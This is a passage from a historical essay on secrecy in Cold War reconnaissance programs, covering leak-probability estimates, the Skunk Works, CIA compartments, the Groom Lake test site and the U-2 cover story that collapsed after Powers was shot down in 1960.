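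The estimates may be too low for one reason and too high for another. Grimes deliberately overstated the number of people involved to give the secret-keepers the benefit of the doubt. For the NSA, he counted its entire staff. If only 300 of its 30,000 employees had known, the same calculation would make p a hundred times higher. But he could study only secrets that had come out, and those that never did would presumably have lower leak rates. He acknowledged this possible bias.

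Readers criticized the paper on the journal's website. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the equations for groups that shrink over time made the total chance of exposure fall as the years pass, which is impossible. The results for groups of fixed size were unaffected. Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when the rate in one was more than 50 times higher than in the others. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, corrected the equation but kept the lowest leak rate from 2016, so the evidence for p was no better. Robbins's objection still stands, and no figure of this kind can show how likely Lockheed's secrets were to leak.

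### Where the formula misleads

Even with a good estimate of p, the formula would still be unreliable, because leaks are not independent. People in the same organization share the same managers, morale and security officers, and a foreign spy who recruits one of them may ask about the others. Once a newspaper has part of a story, more insiders may be willing to confirm it.

Differences in leak rates between programs can greatly change the odds of keeping a secret, even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose that half of all secret programs are so well run that nobody ever leaks, while in the other half each person has a yearly chance of 0.001. The average is still 0.0005, but a program of 2,000 people now has about a 50 percent chance of lasting five years without a leak, where the simple formula gave less than 1 percent. A large, well-run program may therefore be safer than a small,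 careless one.

In the formula, N should include only witting people, meaning those who have been told the true purpose of the work. A supplier's machinist who makes a valve without knowing that it is for a spy plane cannot give away the spy plane. The formula also treats all leaks as equal, although one witting person might confirm that a secret aircraft exists while another could hand over its drawings.

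These programs also needed far more people than the Skunk Works employed. The U-2 depended on the Air Force and on the makers of its engines, cameras and film. CORONA was larger still. Johnson found 1,206 people working in quality control on the Agena-D, and they were only one department of one contractor. A team of 81 in Burbank could make the U-2's design easier to protect, but thousands of people elsewhere still had to work on parts of the secret without learning the rest.

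### Did secrecy make the work faster?

The Skunk Works was building aircraft quickly before it took on covert projects. It delivered the XP-80 in 143 days, against the 180 that Johnson remembered promising. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* implies a tighter limit of 150 days, and adds that the formal contract arrived four months after work had begun. The XP-80 was a military secret in wartime, but the Army Air Forces bought it under their own name. Later the group designed the JetStar, a small passenger jet with no secret purpose, in eight months with 55 engineers. When the Navy ordered a somewhat more complicated version, the job took 27 months. Rich blamed the 300 people the Navy sent to a design review that six had attended the first time. The XP-80 and the original JetStar were both finished quickly because the team was small and the customer left it alone.

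Secrecy helped keep customers and managers away. Johnson thought few companies could copy the Skunk Works because their executives would not tolerate an independent group that security rules prevented them from inspecting. His own executives tolerated it, and the rules gave him a respectable reason to turn visitors away.

A contractor that had already done secret work could also move faster on the next job. In August 1959 a government panel chose between Lockheed and Convair. Convair's design was harder for radar to detect, and some of the CIA's representatives preferred it, but the Air Force members feared that Convair would repeat the delays and overruns of its B-58 bomber. Lockheed had delivered the U-2 on time, and the CIA had already cleared the key people in Lockheed's secure workshop. The panel chose Lockheed on condition that it prove by 1 January 1960 that it could make its aircraft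 harder to detect.

But secrecy also slowed the A-12 down. Lockheed rejected up to 80 percent of the early titanium deliveries from its supplier, the Titanium Metals Corporation. The trouble ended only in 1961, when CIA project officials told the company what the metal was for and how urgently it was needed. Nobody yet had good quality control for milling titanium, so secrecy was only part of the cause. Still, the supplier had worked for a year or more on a difficult product without knowing why Lockheed was so demanding.

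The radar tests had a similar problem. Lockheed objected to the original test site because its pylon could not hold the full-scale model and because drivers on a nearby highway could see it. The testing firm agreed on 10 September 1959 to move its equipment, but the model was not in place until 18 November. The move took ten weeks of a four-month contract, though the weak pylon would have caused some delay even if the site had been hidden from the road.

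### Planned and actual dates

| Program | Milestone | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | First flight | 2 August 1955 | 4 August 1955, after an accidental hop on 1 August |
| U-2 | In operation | Early July 1956 | 4 July 1956, over the Soviet Union |
| A-12 | First flight | May 1961 | April 1962 |
| CORONA | In operation | June 1959 | August 1960, first film from orbit |

Johnson set 2 August 1955 as the deadline for the U-2's first flight in a 23-page report, which he wrote little more than a week after he received permission to start. The aircraft was so light that it took off unintentionally during a taxi test on 1 August. It made its first intended flight on 4 August, a little over eight months after Eisenhower approved the project. Land's group had promised on 5 November 1954 to have the aircraft operating within 20 months. A U-2 first crossed into the Soviet Union on 4 July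 1956, one day before that period ended.

Bell's rival X-16 gives some idea of the difference Johnson made. Bell was building it for the same purpose under a normal Air Force program and did not expect to finish a prototype before the spring of 1956. The Air Force canceled it once the U-2 was flying.

The schedule held partly because Johnson and Baker were willing to start with less than the best equipment. Baker needed almost a year to build the camera he wanted, but Johnson had promised an aircraft in eight months. So Baker reworked the lenses of existing Air Force cameras in a few weeks, and the early aircraft carried those cameras while Hycon built the new one. In January 1957, another of Baker's cameras, with a 180-inch lens, proved too sensitive to the aircraft's vibration, and the engineers shelved it. This caused no delay because they already had a camera that worked.

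The A-12 had no such fallback. In June 1959 Lockheed offered to complete an earlier version by January 1961. Redesigning the aircraft to reduce its radar reflection lowered its altitude so much that Bissell, who had promised the president a certain height, was very upset. Johnson cut 1,000 pounds from the aircraft, added 2,000 pounds of fuel, and wrote in his log that the project had "no performance margins left". Air friction would heat parts of the skin to almost 900 degrees Fahrenheit. The engineers needed fuels, lubricants and hydraulic fluids that did not yet exist, and Corning, the glass company, took three years to make a camera window that would not distort the picture. Late wings and engines delayed the first flight until April 1962, and the cost more than doubled.

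CORONA was difficult because nobody had ever brought a film capsule back from orbit. The first flight, in February 1959, probably never reached a stable orbit. In April a capsule came down near the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen, thousands of miles from the recovery crews in the Pacific. The first camera flew in June 1959, when the system was supposed to be operating, but its rocket failed to reach orbit. Film broke in the vacuum on later flights. On one, the capsule pointed the wrong way when its braking rocket fired, so it rose instead of descending. In April 1960 the camera finally ran through all its film, but the project lost the capsule. The thirteenth flight, in August 1960, carried test instruments in place of a camera, and the Navy recovered its capsule from the ocean. The fourteenth brought back film a week later.

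Rich gave Johnson some of the credit for this recovery. Good Science Project quotes him as saying that Johnson set up a small Skunk Works at the missile division after twelve failures and, "coincidentally or not", the thirteenth shot succeeded. Coincidence is more likely if Rich meant the Agena-D, the version that Johnson is known to have reorganized, because it first flew in 1962, after the thirteenth shot. The project had launched twelve times in sixteen months and corrected faults after each flight, which is enough to explain why the thirteenth worked.

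### A hydrogen aircraft and an Air Force satellite

The U-2, the A-12 and CORONA are famous because they eventually worked, so two less successful projects of the same period give a fairer test of the method.

In 1956 the Air Force secretly hired Lockheed to build a reconnaissance aircraft that burned liquid hydrogen, a project codenamed SUNTAN. The aircraft was to fly at two and a half times the speed of sound, near 100,000 feet, and Johnson expected to have a prototype in the air in about 18 months. Hydrogen carries far more energy per pound than jet fuel but takes up far more room. The tanks filled most of the fuselage, so extra range required a bigger aircraft with more drag. Johnson concluded that he could extend the range very little and advised the Air Force to stop. The Air Force wound the project down before Lockheed had built the aircraft. Later estimates put the cost by then at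 $100 million or more.

SUNTAN had the same manager and workshop as the U-2 and equally strict secrecy, and it stayed out of public view until the 1970s. It still failed because its fuel did not suit the job. To his credit, Johnson admitted this early, when he could have kept the contract going.

The other comparison is SAMOS, the reconnaissance satellite that the Air Force continued to develop from WS-117L after splitting off CORONA. Its engineers planned to develop the film in orbit, scan it and send the pictures down by radio. Lockheed had held the prime contract since October 1956, well before CORONA existed, but the first SAMOS launch, in October 1960, failed. A second satellite reached orbit in January 1961 but returned little of use. Since CORONA had already returned film by then, SAMOS seems at first to show how a satellite program fared without a small, secret organization.

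The later history of SAMOS weakens that conclusion. In the late summer of 1960, the Air Force put the program under a small office that reported directly to its civilian secretary, an arrangement much like Bissell's. The new office concentrated on versions that returned film in capsules, as CORONA did. These versions flew in 1961 and 1962, but none returned any film, and the Air Force then abandoned them. The same office did go on to build a successful satellite, GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963. A short chain of command evidently helped, but it did not guarantee that a satellite would work or be ready early.

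### People, proven technology and the president

People who doubt the method often credit Johnson's own ability instead. Hall Hibbard, who hired Johnson, used to say that Johnson could "see air". Rich once mentioned a shock wave that would strike an aircraft's tail, and Johnson guessed on the spot that the temperature there would be 600 degrees. Rich spent two hours with a calculator and got 614.

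Good Science Project argues that Johnson's method mattered more than Johnson himself. Its best evidence is the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the Skunk Works developed after he had retired. Denys Overholser, a mathematician in the group, found the key idea in a Soviet paper on radar, and Rich backed him. Johnson dismissed the calculations as "theoretical claptrap" and lost a quarter betting against them. The example shows that the Skunk Works could succeed without Johnson's judgment. But Rich had learned the business from him and inherited many of his staff, so it does not show that strangers could have done the same by following Johnson's 14 rules.

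Imitators of the method did badly. For the Cheyenne helicopter, Johnson had the manager and six senior supervisors shadow his operation for six months. Within another six months, the new group's purchasing department was larger than Johnson's entire engineering department. He blamed the Army, which had ten centers involved and nobody in overall charge. If he was right, the method depends on an exceptional customer as well as an exceptional designer.

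The use of proven technology fits the record better than secrecy or Johnson's leadership does. The XP-80 flew with an existing British engine. The U-2 had a new and very light airframe, but its engine was already in production and its first cameras were modified Air Force ones. Both aircraft were on time. The A-12, CORONA and SUNTAN all depended on something that nobody had built before, and they were late or never finished, although all three were secret and Johnson ran two of them. Five projects are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a small secret team could build a new airframe very quickly around existing engines and equipment, and had much less advantage when the equipment had to be invented.

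Presidential priority explains less about speed, since Eisenhower backed all three projects. It mattered most when a project was in trouble. ARPA tried to cut CORONA's flights before the first launch, and an ordinary program would have had difficulty getting money for a thirteenth attempt after twelve failures in a row.

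## Compartments: deciding who may know

Most of the people these programs needed worked outside the Skunk Works, so the CIA had to decide person by person who would learn what the work was for. It used compartments to exclude anyone whose job did not require that knowledge, however senior or trustworthy.

### Levels, clearances and trade secrets

To read a secret document, a person needs a clearance that covers its classification level and a "need to know", meaning that his job requires the information. Outside a compartment, whoever holds the document decides who needs to know, so a colleague with the right clearance and a plausible reason may well get to read it. Inside a compartment, the document carries a codeword, and its holder may show it only to people on that codeword's list.

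Pedlow and Welzenbach had to respect this difference in their own book. Their footnotes mark some sources Secret and others "TS Codeword", meaning Top Secret and inside a compartment. They kept the book at Secret so that more officials could read it, so they could describe satellites only in very general terms. The CIA issued it in 1992, twenty years after the last CORONA flight.

Lockheed could decide which employees saw a design that was only a company secret, and it could show the design to a customer or sell it. If an employee talked, the company could dismiss or sue him. In a government compartment, an official decides who may know, even inside the company, and an employee who talks may go to prison.

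### Getting onto the list

After the CIA took responsibility for the U-2's security, its Office of Security decided which contractor employees needed clearances. It also planned the physical protection for each factory and devised the procedures that kept a large number of contracts from being traced to the agency. Pedlow and Welzenbach call the work time-consuming and costly.

In such programs, the firm usually proposed an employee for a job that required knowing the secret. Investigators checked his past, and a government official decided whether to admit him. A security officer then briefed him on the true purpose of the work and what he must not say about it, and added his name to the list. The official could still turn down an engineer with a spotless record because the program had enough engineers.

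According to the CIA's history of CORONA's management, Bissell at first personally approved each new clearance, for contractors as well as officials. So a Lockheed manager in California who wanted one more engineer on the project needed approval from a senior CIA officer in Washington. This kept the number of people cleared small, but the practice must have become harder to sustain after January 1959, when Bissell took charge of all the agency's covert operations and had less time for CORONA.

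The CIA also kept lists of who received documents. In 1976, four years after the last CORONA launch, it made twelve numbered copies of its history of the program and listed the recipients, including Itek, in the front.

### How quickly the controls appeared

Officials insisted on secrecy before the U-2 had formal approval. Johnson noted after his visit to Washington in November 1954 that if he did not talk quietly, he might have to take a leave of absence from Lockheed to do the job. The organized controls took longer:

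| Step | Date | Time after approval |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA briefs the head of its photo-interpretation division, who starts a compartment there | 13 December 1954 | 19 days |
| Bissell's staff acquires its own security officers | First half of 1955 | Up to 7 months |
| Bissell and Johnson find a test site | 12 April 1955 | 4½ months |
| The Air Force and Navy agree that the CIA has primary responsibility for security | 29 April 1955 | 5 months |
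| The first aircraft reaches the site | 25 July 1955 | 8 months |
| Regular flights for workers begin | 3 October 1955 | 10 months |

Lockheed's engineers started work within a week of Eisenhower's approval, so they did much of the design before most of these controls existed. The project probably stayed secret during those months because Lockheed already had a closed workshop and few officials yet knew about the aircraft. The test site, which would have been the hardest to improvise, was ready when the first U-2 needed it.

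When the A-12 program began, the CIA already had a security staff with four years' experience and a cleared workshop in Burbank. The A-12 made its first flight from the same Nevada site as the U-2.

Arthur Lundahl's photo-interpretation division had only 13 people when Dulles and Bissell briefed him, and he began planning within that group for the film the U-2 would bring back. The CIA later created a separate compartment for the pictures, with its own list of people cleared to see them. Pedlow and Welzenbach call this compartment the most important part of the U-2's security program. The separation made sense because a mechanic could service the aircraft without seeing what it had photographed. But it often limited how the CIA's own analysts could use the pictures, which were the purpose of the project.

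### Groom Lake

Lockheed could not test an aircraft as odd as the U-2 at an ordinary airfield without people asking about it. On 12 April 1955 Lockheed's chief test pilot, Tony LeVier, took Bissell, Ritland and Johnson up in a small plane to look for a remote site. They spotted an old airstrip beside Groom Lake, a dry lake bed next to the government's nuclear test site in Nevada. They debated landing on the strip, but LeVier landed elsewhere and the four men walked over to it. The strip had looked paved from the air, but it was packed earth that had turned to ankle-deep dust. If LeVier had landed there, the plane would probably have nosed over with the project's leading figures on board.

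The project's managers decided to build a paved runway because rain running off the nearby mountains flooded the lake bed. In July Lockheed removed the first U-2's wings and tail and wrapped the aircraft in tarpaulins, and an Air Force transport carried it to the site.

The workers were harder to move discreetly. Lockheed's people lived around Burbank, so from 3 October an Air Force transport flew them to Nevada on Monday mornings and home on Friday evenings. It also carried supplies and visitors. Cunningham, the project's administrative officer, called it "Bissell's Narrow-Gauge Airline". On 17 November one of these planes crashed on its way to the site, killing all 14 people aboard in the deadliest accident of the U-2 program. The dead included the project's security officer, four members of his staff, and employees of Lockheed and Hycon.

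The crash was partly a result of secrecy, since workers at an ordinary test field would have driven to work. The program also lost five of its security staff at once, because the same few people had to travel back and forth to a site closed to outsiders.

The site's location did not help if a U-2 had to land somewhere else. Bissell and Ritland therefore had the Air Force deliver sealed orders for an emergency landing to every air base in the continental United States. This let the Air Force prepare hundreds of people to help without putting them on the list. In April 1956 a U-2 on a test flight lost its engine near the Mississippi River. A general in the Pentagon telephoned the commander of Kirtland Air Force Base, near Albuquerque, and told him about the orders. The commander was to expect an unusual aircraft within half an hour, keep everyone away from it and get it into a hangar. The pilot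 glided more than 300 miles and landed there.

The U.S. government kept the name of Groom Lake secret far longer than the aircraft. For decades it denied that the site, better known as Area 51, existed (Los Angeles Times, 2013). The CIA acknowledged the site in August 2013, in the less redacted history that Richelson had requested in 2005. By then the site had served many other programs. Richelson (2013) later published documents on its use for the Air Force's stealth aircraft and for Soviet MiG fighters that the United States had secretly obtained.

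### The closed plant for CORONA

Lockheed leased space at the Hiller plant, a helicopter factory near Palo Alto, California, to fit CORONA's camera and film capsule together with its own structures. The CIA blacked out the plant's name in the CORONA history it released in 2006. On Lockheed's organization chart, the group there was called Advanced Engineering Test and reported to the office in Sunnyvale that ran the Agena upper stage.

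Crews from Itek and Fairchild worked alongside Lockheed's employees and the government staff, looking after their companies' cameras. General Electric's crew looked after the capsule until July 1961, when Lockheed's engineers took over the testing. A fence and a round-the-clock guard kept other people out. Staff arranged purchasing and shipping so that suppliers would not learn where the plant was or what it did. Telephone and teletype lines, open day and night, linked the plant with the camera makers in Boston and New York, the capsule's builders in Philadelphia, Kodak in Rochester and government offices on both coasts.

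People could speak freely inside the plant, and the CIA credits this with much of the plant's success. Technicians, assemblers and mechanics suggested changes as often as the designers did. The engineers could put a change into the hardware quickly, with less procedure than a large factory would have needed. The CIA chose this arrangement and so has a reason to praise it, but Johnson had reported the same benefit in Burbank.

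The plant was in an ordinary industrial area, so its staff also had to keep its purpose from the neighbors. When a union called a strike, workers who knew the secret stood on the picket line in front of the CORONA building and let Lockheed's people through. Fairchild's employees stayed away during such disturbances in case somebody recognized them and identified their employer. When outsiders asked questions, the staff usually answered "no comment". According to the CIA, the news media never learned what the plant was for.

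Secrecy was harder to keep at Vandenberg, the Air Force launch base in California, because cleared and uncleared people worked in the same building. Before each launch, engineers had to connect the camera section to the Agena and run the two together. They put a small shed called the "doghouse" over the camera section and always kept a cleared person inside. The equipment heated the shed, so they installed a fan. They bent one of its blades to tick against the guard and cover the sound of the camera, and the base's maintenance workers could not understand why nobody wanted the fan repaired.

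Secrecy caused a more serious problem with deliveries to Vandenberg. The camera section arrived with small rockets and igniters already installed, and base rules required a police escort with lights and sirens for any truck carrying explosives. Lockheed obtained a state permit and fitted the truck with removable warning signs. The driver displayed the signs on the highway, turned off near the base, took them down and drove in as an ordinary freight delivery. The rule was meant to protect people on the base, and the guards at the gate did not know the truck was breaking it.

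### Why the lists grew

Most additions to the list had sensible reasons. Often the easiest way to stop an outsider from asking about the secret was to tell him some or all of it. When Johnson ordered altimeters marked up to 80,000 feet, the Kollman Instrument Company was surprised, because its instruments went up to only 45,000. The CIA's security staff quickly briefed several Kollman officials and put out a story that the altimeters were for experimental rocket planes. The strikers at the Hiller plant are another example. In the leak formula discussed earlier, each briefing raises the number of people who might talk, but the formula leaves out the harm a curious person can do by asking questions in public.

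Other people were cleared because their work required it. By January 1959 the CIA had given CORONA clearances to every member of the committee that chose photographic targets, which included the Army, Navy and Air Force. At Vandenberg the program cleared some of the Agena crew, and these crewmen and the camera specialists then solved many of the problems that appeared in testing. The launch crews eventually had as much say in preparing a flight as the designers did.

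Whole projects could also be brought into the compartment. In the spring of 1959 the Army asked for its own satellite to map the Soviet Union accurately enough to locate strategic targets. A separate program would have competed with CORONA for launch facilities and might have exposed it, so the CIA and the Defense Department placed the Army's project, ARGON, inside CORONA's organization. This protected the secret but brought in another set of officials and engineers. The CORONA plant grew from about 3,100 square feet in 1958 to nearly 78,000 in 1965.

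As the lists grew, it became harder to keep the secret from colleagues who were not on them. Nobody in Bissell's office worked only on CORONA. In February 1959 the CIA merged the office with its other air operations to save staff and money, so people with and without CORONA clearances sat side by side. The office had to hold its staff meetings in two sessions, write two sets of minutes and send the CORONA set only to those on the list. Asking an uncleared officer to leave halfway through a meeting would also have shown him that there was something to hide.

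In March 1964 the Air Force dissolved the office that supported CORONA's operations. On paper the office belonged to the Space Systems Division, the Air Force's regular organization for satellites, but it answered to the National Reconnaissance Office, which was itself secret. According to the CIA's history, the primary reason for the closure was the office's "corroded security." A lesser reason was that the Defense Department had by then imposed secrecy on all military satellites, so the office no longer needed its cover. What weakened the office's security is unknown, because the CIA withheld the history's section on cover and security.

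The explanation may also be incomplete. Brockway McMillan, the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, had been trying since 1963 to take CORONA away from the CIA and give it to Robert Greer, the general who ran the Air Force's secret satellite office. Poor security may have been the real reason for the change, but the group that replaced the dissolved office reported directly to Greer's organization, which moved the work closer to him.

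### Congress

Dulles told four members of Congress about the U-2. On 24 February 1956 he briefed Leverett Saltonstall and Richard Russell, the ranking members of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its subcommittee on the CIA. On their advice he then briefed John Taber and Clarence Cannon, the ranking members of the House Appropriations Committee. Eisenhower had approved the program fifteen months before the first briefing, and the aircraft had been flying for more than six months, so the four had no chance to question the design or the price.

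Dulles told no other members of Congress for the next four years. The House Armed Services Committee, which had its own subcommittee on the CIA, heard about the U-2 only after the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. Bissell did not notify the West German authorities either when he moved the first group of U-2s to Wiesbaden, one of the busiest airfields in their country, in June 1956.

The argument for telling so few members of Congress was that any of them could have ended the program with one remark. But Congress was the only body outside the executive branch that could have asked whether flights over the Soviet Union were worth the risk of losing a plane. The four members who knew had been told in confidence, so they were in a poor position to start that debate.

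### Errors that outsiders might have caught

Engineers find mistakes partly by showing their work to people who weren't involved in it, and compartments reduce the number of people who can see it. The A-12's titanium supplier struggled until the CIA told it what the metal was for. At Vandenberg, cleared launch crews helped solve problems that the camera specialists might have missed alone. Both examples suggest that some people the CIA left out could have helped sooner.

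The closed CORONA plant also had no formal quality assurance program until 1961. Its managers instead frequently reminded each worker about personal responsibility. Many of CORONA's early flights failed, and the lack of inspection may have contributed. Secrecy did not require that lack of inspection, since the plant remained closed after it introduced formal quality assurance. Johnson thought the Agena project, which was much less secret, had far too many inspectors.

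The 1963 record is also evidence against blaming compartmentation for failures. That year the government launched 16 satellites from CORONA and two related programs, and 12 of the flights failed wholly or partly. The CIA traced many of the year's faults to human error. Two of the failures came from Douglas's Thor booster and seven from Lockheed's Agena, both built outside the closed plant. Only three came from the camera or the capsule, the most secret parts of the system. The comparison is rough, because rockets and cameras fail for different reasons.

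Compartments had a clearer effect on who reviewed the work. When Joseph Charyk, the Air Force's under secretary, wanted a proper systems engineering contract for CORONA, Lockheed objected to letting in an outside group. The Air Force gave the job to Lockheed, which directed the engineering of a system it was also building. In November 1963, after the run of failures, Albert Wheelon, the CIA's head of science and technology, recommended that the agency check how well Lockheed was doing the systems engineering.

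That month Wheelon also convened a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell to find out what was spoiling CORONA's pictures. The panel finished in February 1964, and the CIA judged its findings very valuable for CORONA and later systems. Outside experts could work inside the compartment if invited, but the people who invited them were also responsible for the program. In 1966 the National Reconnaissance Office made a more permanent arrangement. It gave engineers from the Aerospace Corporation, a company supported by Air Force contracts, free access to data from the firms that made the camera and capsule, but no technical influence over their work.

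## Cover stories for aircraft that people could see

Compartments limited what insiders knew, but airline pilots and other outsiders could still see a U-2 in flight. The tarpaulins around the first U-2 and the remote test site were meant to conceal that the aircraft existed. For people who would see it anyway, the CIA needed a cover story, in which it acknowledged the aircraft but lied about its purpose. The government also used a cover story for CORONA, presenting the launches as a scientific program called Discoverer, because it could not hide rockets launched from the California coast.

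A cover story must fit the facts that outsiders can check, such as an aircraft's shape and where it lands. It must remain believable after an accident, when strangers may have the wreckage or the pilot. Everyone who will have to repeat it, from the base commander to the pilot, must know it beforehand. The U-2's story fitted the visible facts for four years, then failed within a week of the first crash on hostile ground.

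### A weather plane from a civilian agency

Bissell's staff began work on a cover story for the U-2 in February 1956, as the aircraft was finishing its tests. They needed a reason to send it overseas, where its glider wings and odd landing gear were certain to make people curious. Bissell chose high-altitude weather research by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the civilian agency that became NASA in 1958. This fitted what people could see, since a weather plane has good reason to fly high, carry instruments and use airfields around the world. The story needed approval from Hugh Dryden, NACA's top official, as well as Air Force intelligence, the Air Weather Service and several Air Force commands. They had all agreed by the end of March.

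Oddly, Bissell's staff adopted a weather story in the same month that the Soviets discredited another one. In January and February the Air Force had launched 516 camera-carrying balloons toward the Soviet Union and China and described them as weather research. The Soviet government collected the gasbags and cameras that came down on its territory and displayed them in Moscow. Eisenhower stopped the project, and on 7 February the State Department told Moscow that it would release no more "weather research" balloons. Bissell's staff can hardly have expected Moscow to believe the new story, so it was mainly useful with the public and with people living near the bases.

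NACA announced the U-2 on 7 May 1956, three days after the CIA's first detachment finished moving to Lakenheath, an air base in England. According to the press release, which Pedlow and Welzenbach summarize, the Air Weather Service would fly a Lockheed aircraft to study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays at heights up to 55,000 feet. The U-2 had already reached 72,000 feet in tests.

*U-2 Public Announcement in 1956* (Shinley, 2000) reproduces the start of the United Press report that the *Washington Post* printed on its front page. Dryden described a new Air Force plane that could reach ten miles, or about 53,000 feet, "as a matter of routine". The reporter added that it might help to detect Soviet atomic tests. Readers could learn the aircraft's name and roughly what it did, but not that its real job was photography or that its ceiling was more than three miles higher than reported.

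NACA's cover story included the test site at Groom Lake, which it called Watertown. According to Roadrunners Internationale's *Mayday For The U-2*, a 1956 press release admitted that the Watertown airstrip existed in Nevada and linked it to "upper atmosphere research". In later decades the government would not admit that the site existed.

The CIA also gave its first U-2 detachment a false name, the 1st Weather Reconnaissance Squadron, Provisional. Provisional Air Force units did not have to report to higher headquarters, so fewer officers had a reason to ask what the squadron was doing.

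Some of the weather work was real. Dulles told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 31 May 1960 that U-2s had photographed the eye of a typhoon from several miles above it, and that such work gave the project "natural cover". The CIA later released his statement. U-2s also visited Britain in May and October 1959 to support a British story about weather sampling. Chris Pocock, in notes published by the National Security Archive (2013), adds an earlier visit in December 1958 and says the trips also let crews practice a new procedure for deploying quickly.

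The cover story did not stop people from noticing the aircraft. When the detachment moved to Wiesbaden, West Germany, in June 1956, its commander hoped to arrive without much notice. But the planes drew a good deal of interest, with their bicycle-style wheels and wings so long that they touched the ground after landing.

### Flying saucers

Many people who saw a U-2 never connected it with NACA's announcement. In the mid-1950s most airliners flew between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, and few people believed that anyone could fly above 60,000. In the early evening an airliner might already be in darkness while a U-2 far above it was still in sunlight. The U-2's silver wings reflected the light, and airline pilots flying west reported fiery objects.

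The Air Force collected such reports in an investigation called Project Blue Book. Its staff regularly telephoned Bissell's office, which compared the sightings with the U-2's flight logs. The investigators could then strike most of the cases off their list, but they could not tell the letter writers what they had seen.

Pedlow and Welzenbach claim that U-2 and later A-12 flights accounted for more than half of all UFO reports in the late 1950s and most of the 1960s. They cite James Cunningham, Bissell's administrative officer, and give no count, so the figure is best read as a participant's estimate. The sightings helped the CIA because witnesses who thought they had seen a flying saucer were not asking questions about Lockheed.

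### Plans for a lost aircraft

After the agencies approved the weather story, Bissell's staff planned what to say if a U-2 went down over hostile territory. Bissell asked his cover officer for a document on press releases, diplomatic action and the suspension of flights, so that they would be "prepared for the worst in a really orderly fashion".

On 21 June 1956, the day after the first U-2 mission over Eastern Europe, Bissell discussed the plan with Killian, Land and General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's aide. Killian and Land disliked it and proposed that if the Soviets brought down a U-2, the United States should admit to the flights and explain that it was making them "to guard against surprise attack". The group put the idea aside to consider later but never did. Bissell's staff then drafted statements for different kinds of accident. Even if the Soviets captured the pilot, the United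 States would keep to the weather story.

Four U-2s crashed that year, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach, and three pilots died. Wilburn Rose was killed in May and Frank Grace in August, both near a runway during training. The other two accidents happened where more people might notice. In September Howard Carey was killed when his aircraft broke up in the air after taking off from Wiesbaden. In December an oxygen leak over Arizona left Robert Ericson too confused to watch his speed, and his aircraft came apart at 270 knots. The airflow sucked him out at 28,000 feet, his parachute opened automatically at 15,000, and he landed unhurt.

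The weather story survived these crashes, but they were an easy test because the aircraft fell in the United States or on the territory of an ally, where no hostile government could examine the wreckage. The crashes should have taught Bissell's staff that a pilot could live through the destruction of a U-2. Another U-2 lost engine power and crash-landed in Japan in September 1959. Lockheed repaired it, and Francis Gary Powers flew it over the Soviet Union the following May.

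### May 1960

Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev in Paris on 16 May 1960. In February he told his intelligence advisers that his great asset at such a meeting was his reputation for honesty, and that if he lost a U-2 during sincere negotiations, the Soviets could display it in Moscow and ruin his effectiveness. He nevertheless allowed one more flight, provided it took place by 1 May.

Powers took off from Peshawar, in Pakistan, to cross the Soviet Union and land in Norway. An antiaircraft missile exploded just behind him near Sverdlovsk, more than a thousand miles inside the country, and he parachuted out. The table lists the events in Washington time.

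| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April, 9:59 p.m. | Powers takes off |
| 1 May, 1:29 a.m. | Soviet radar operators stop tracking the aircraft southwest of Sverdlovsk |
| 1 May, 3:30 a.m. | The CIA's operations center learns that the tracking has stopped |
| 1 May, 3:30 p.m. | Bissell, who was out of town, joins his staff |
| 1 May, end of the day | The staff finishes a revised weather story, with a false flight plan to match |
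| 2 May, late | The American base commander at Adana, Turkey, announces that an aircraft is missing |
| 3 May | NASA reports that a weather plane disappeared on a flight inside Turkey after the pilot radioed that he was having trouble with his oxygen |
| 5 May | Khrushchev announces that Soviet forces have shot down an American spy plane, but does not mention the pilot. The State Department and NASA reply that a weather pilot got lost near the Caucasus |
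| 7 May | Khrushchev reveals that the pilot is alive and has admitted to spying. The State Department concedes that a flight probably took place and denies that Washington authorized it |
| 11 May | Eisenhower takes full responsibility |

In the revised story, Bissell's staff moved the flight to Turkey to hide Pakistan's part in it. They added the oxygen trouble so that, if the Soviets produced wreckage, NASA could claim that the pilot had passed out and the aircraft had flown on. They wrote the story on the assumption that Powers was dead, because they did not believe that anyone could survive a crash from above 70,000 feet.

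Khrushchev released his information in stages to encourage the Americans to commit themselves to their cover story, and it worked. "Our intention here was to confuse the government circles of the United States," he wrote later. According to Reade's *U-2 Spyplanes*, NASA showed reporters a U-2 painted with false NASA markings. The government also sent Moscow a formal note that called Powers a civilian weather pilot and asked what had become of him. The American ambassador in Moscow had cabled soon after Khrushchev's speech on 5 May that the pilot might be alive, but his cable came too late to stop Washington from repeating the story.

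Dulles offered to take the blame and resign, but Eisenhower refused because he did not want to appear to have lost control of his own government. The State Department's denial on 7 May had already given that impression. The denial was also false, as Dulles confirmed three weeks later when he told senators that he had personally ordered the flight under his existing authority.

In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said that the flights had stopped but would not apologize, and the summit ended. According to *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*, Khrushchev also withdrew Eisenhower's invitation to visit the Soviet Union, and Democrats and Republicans quarreled over how the administration had handled the affair.

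The story failed because it could not hold up after an accident, and the planners had evidence of this before Powers took off. Ericson had survived the breakup of his aircraft in 1956. The explosive charge aboard was only big enough to wreck the camera, and tightly rolled film is very hard to destroy. Film that Johnson later tested from a completely burned-out aircraft still gave usable pictures. Pedlow and Welzenbach blame overconfidence after almost four years of successful flights. That explains why Bissell's staff assumed the best case on 1 May, but their plan for the worst case was no better. In 1956 they had decided to keep to the weather story even if the Soviets captured the pilot.

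The CIA had also given Powers little guidance on what to do if he was captured. It told him that he might as well answer Soviet questions, because his interrogators could learn the same things from the aircraft. This was humane and probably realistic, but it meant that the agency expected its pilot to talk while its spokesmen described him as a weatherman. Some of NASA's spokesmen knew only the cover story. In NBC's *A Well Kept Secret* (1962), a radio talk, the Pentagon correspondent Peter Hackes recalled asking NASA's press chief about the missing plane. The press chief confirmed the weather story and truthfully said that he knew nothing more.

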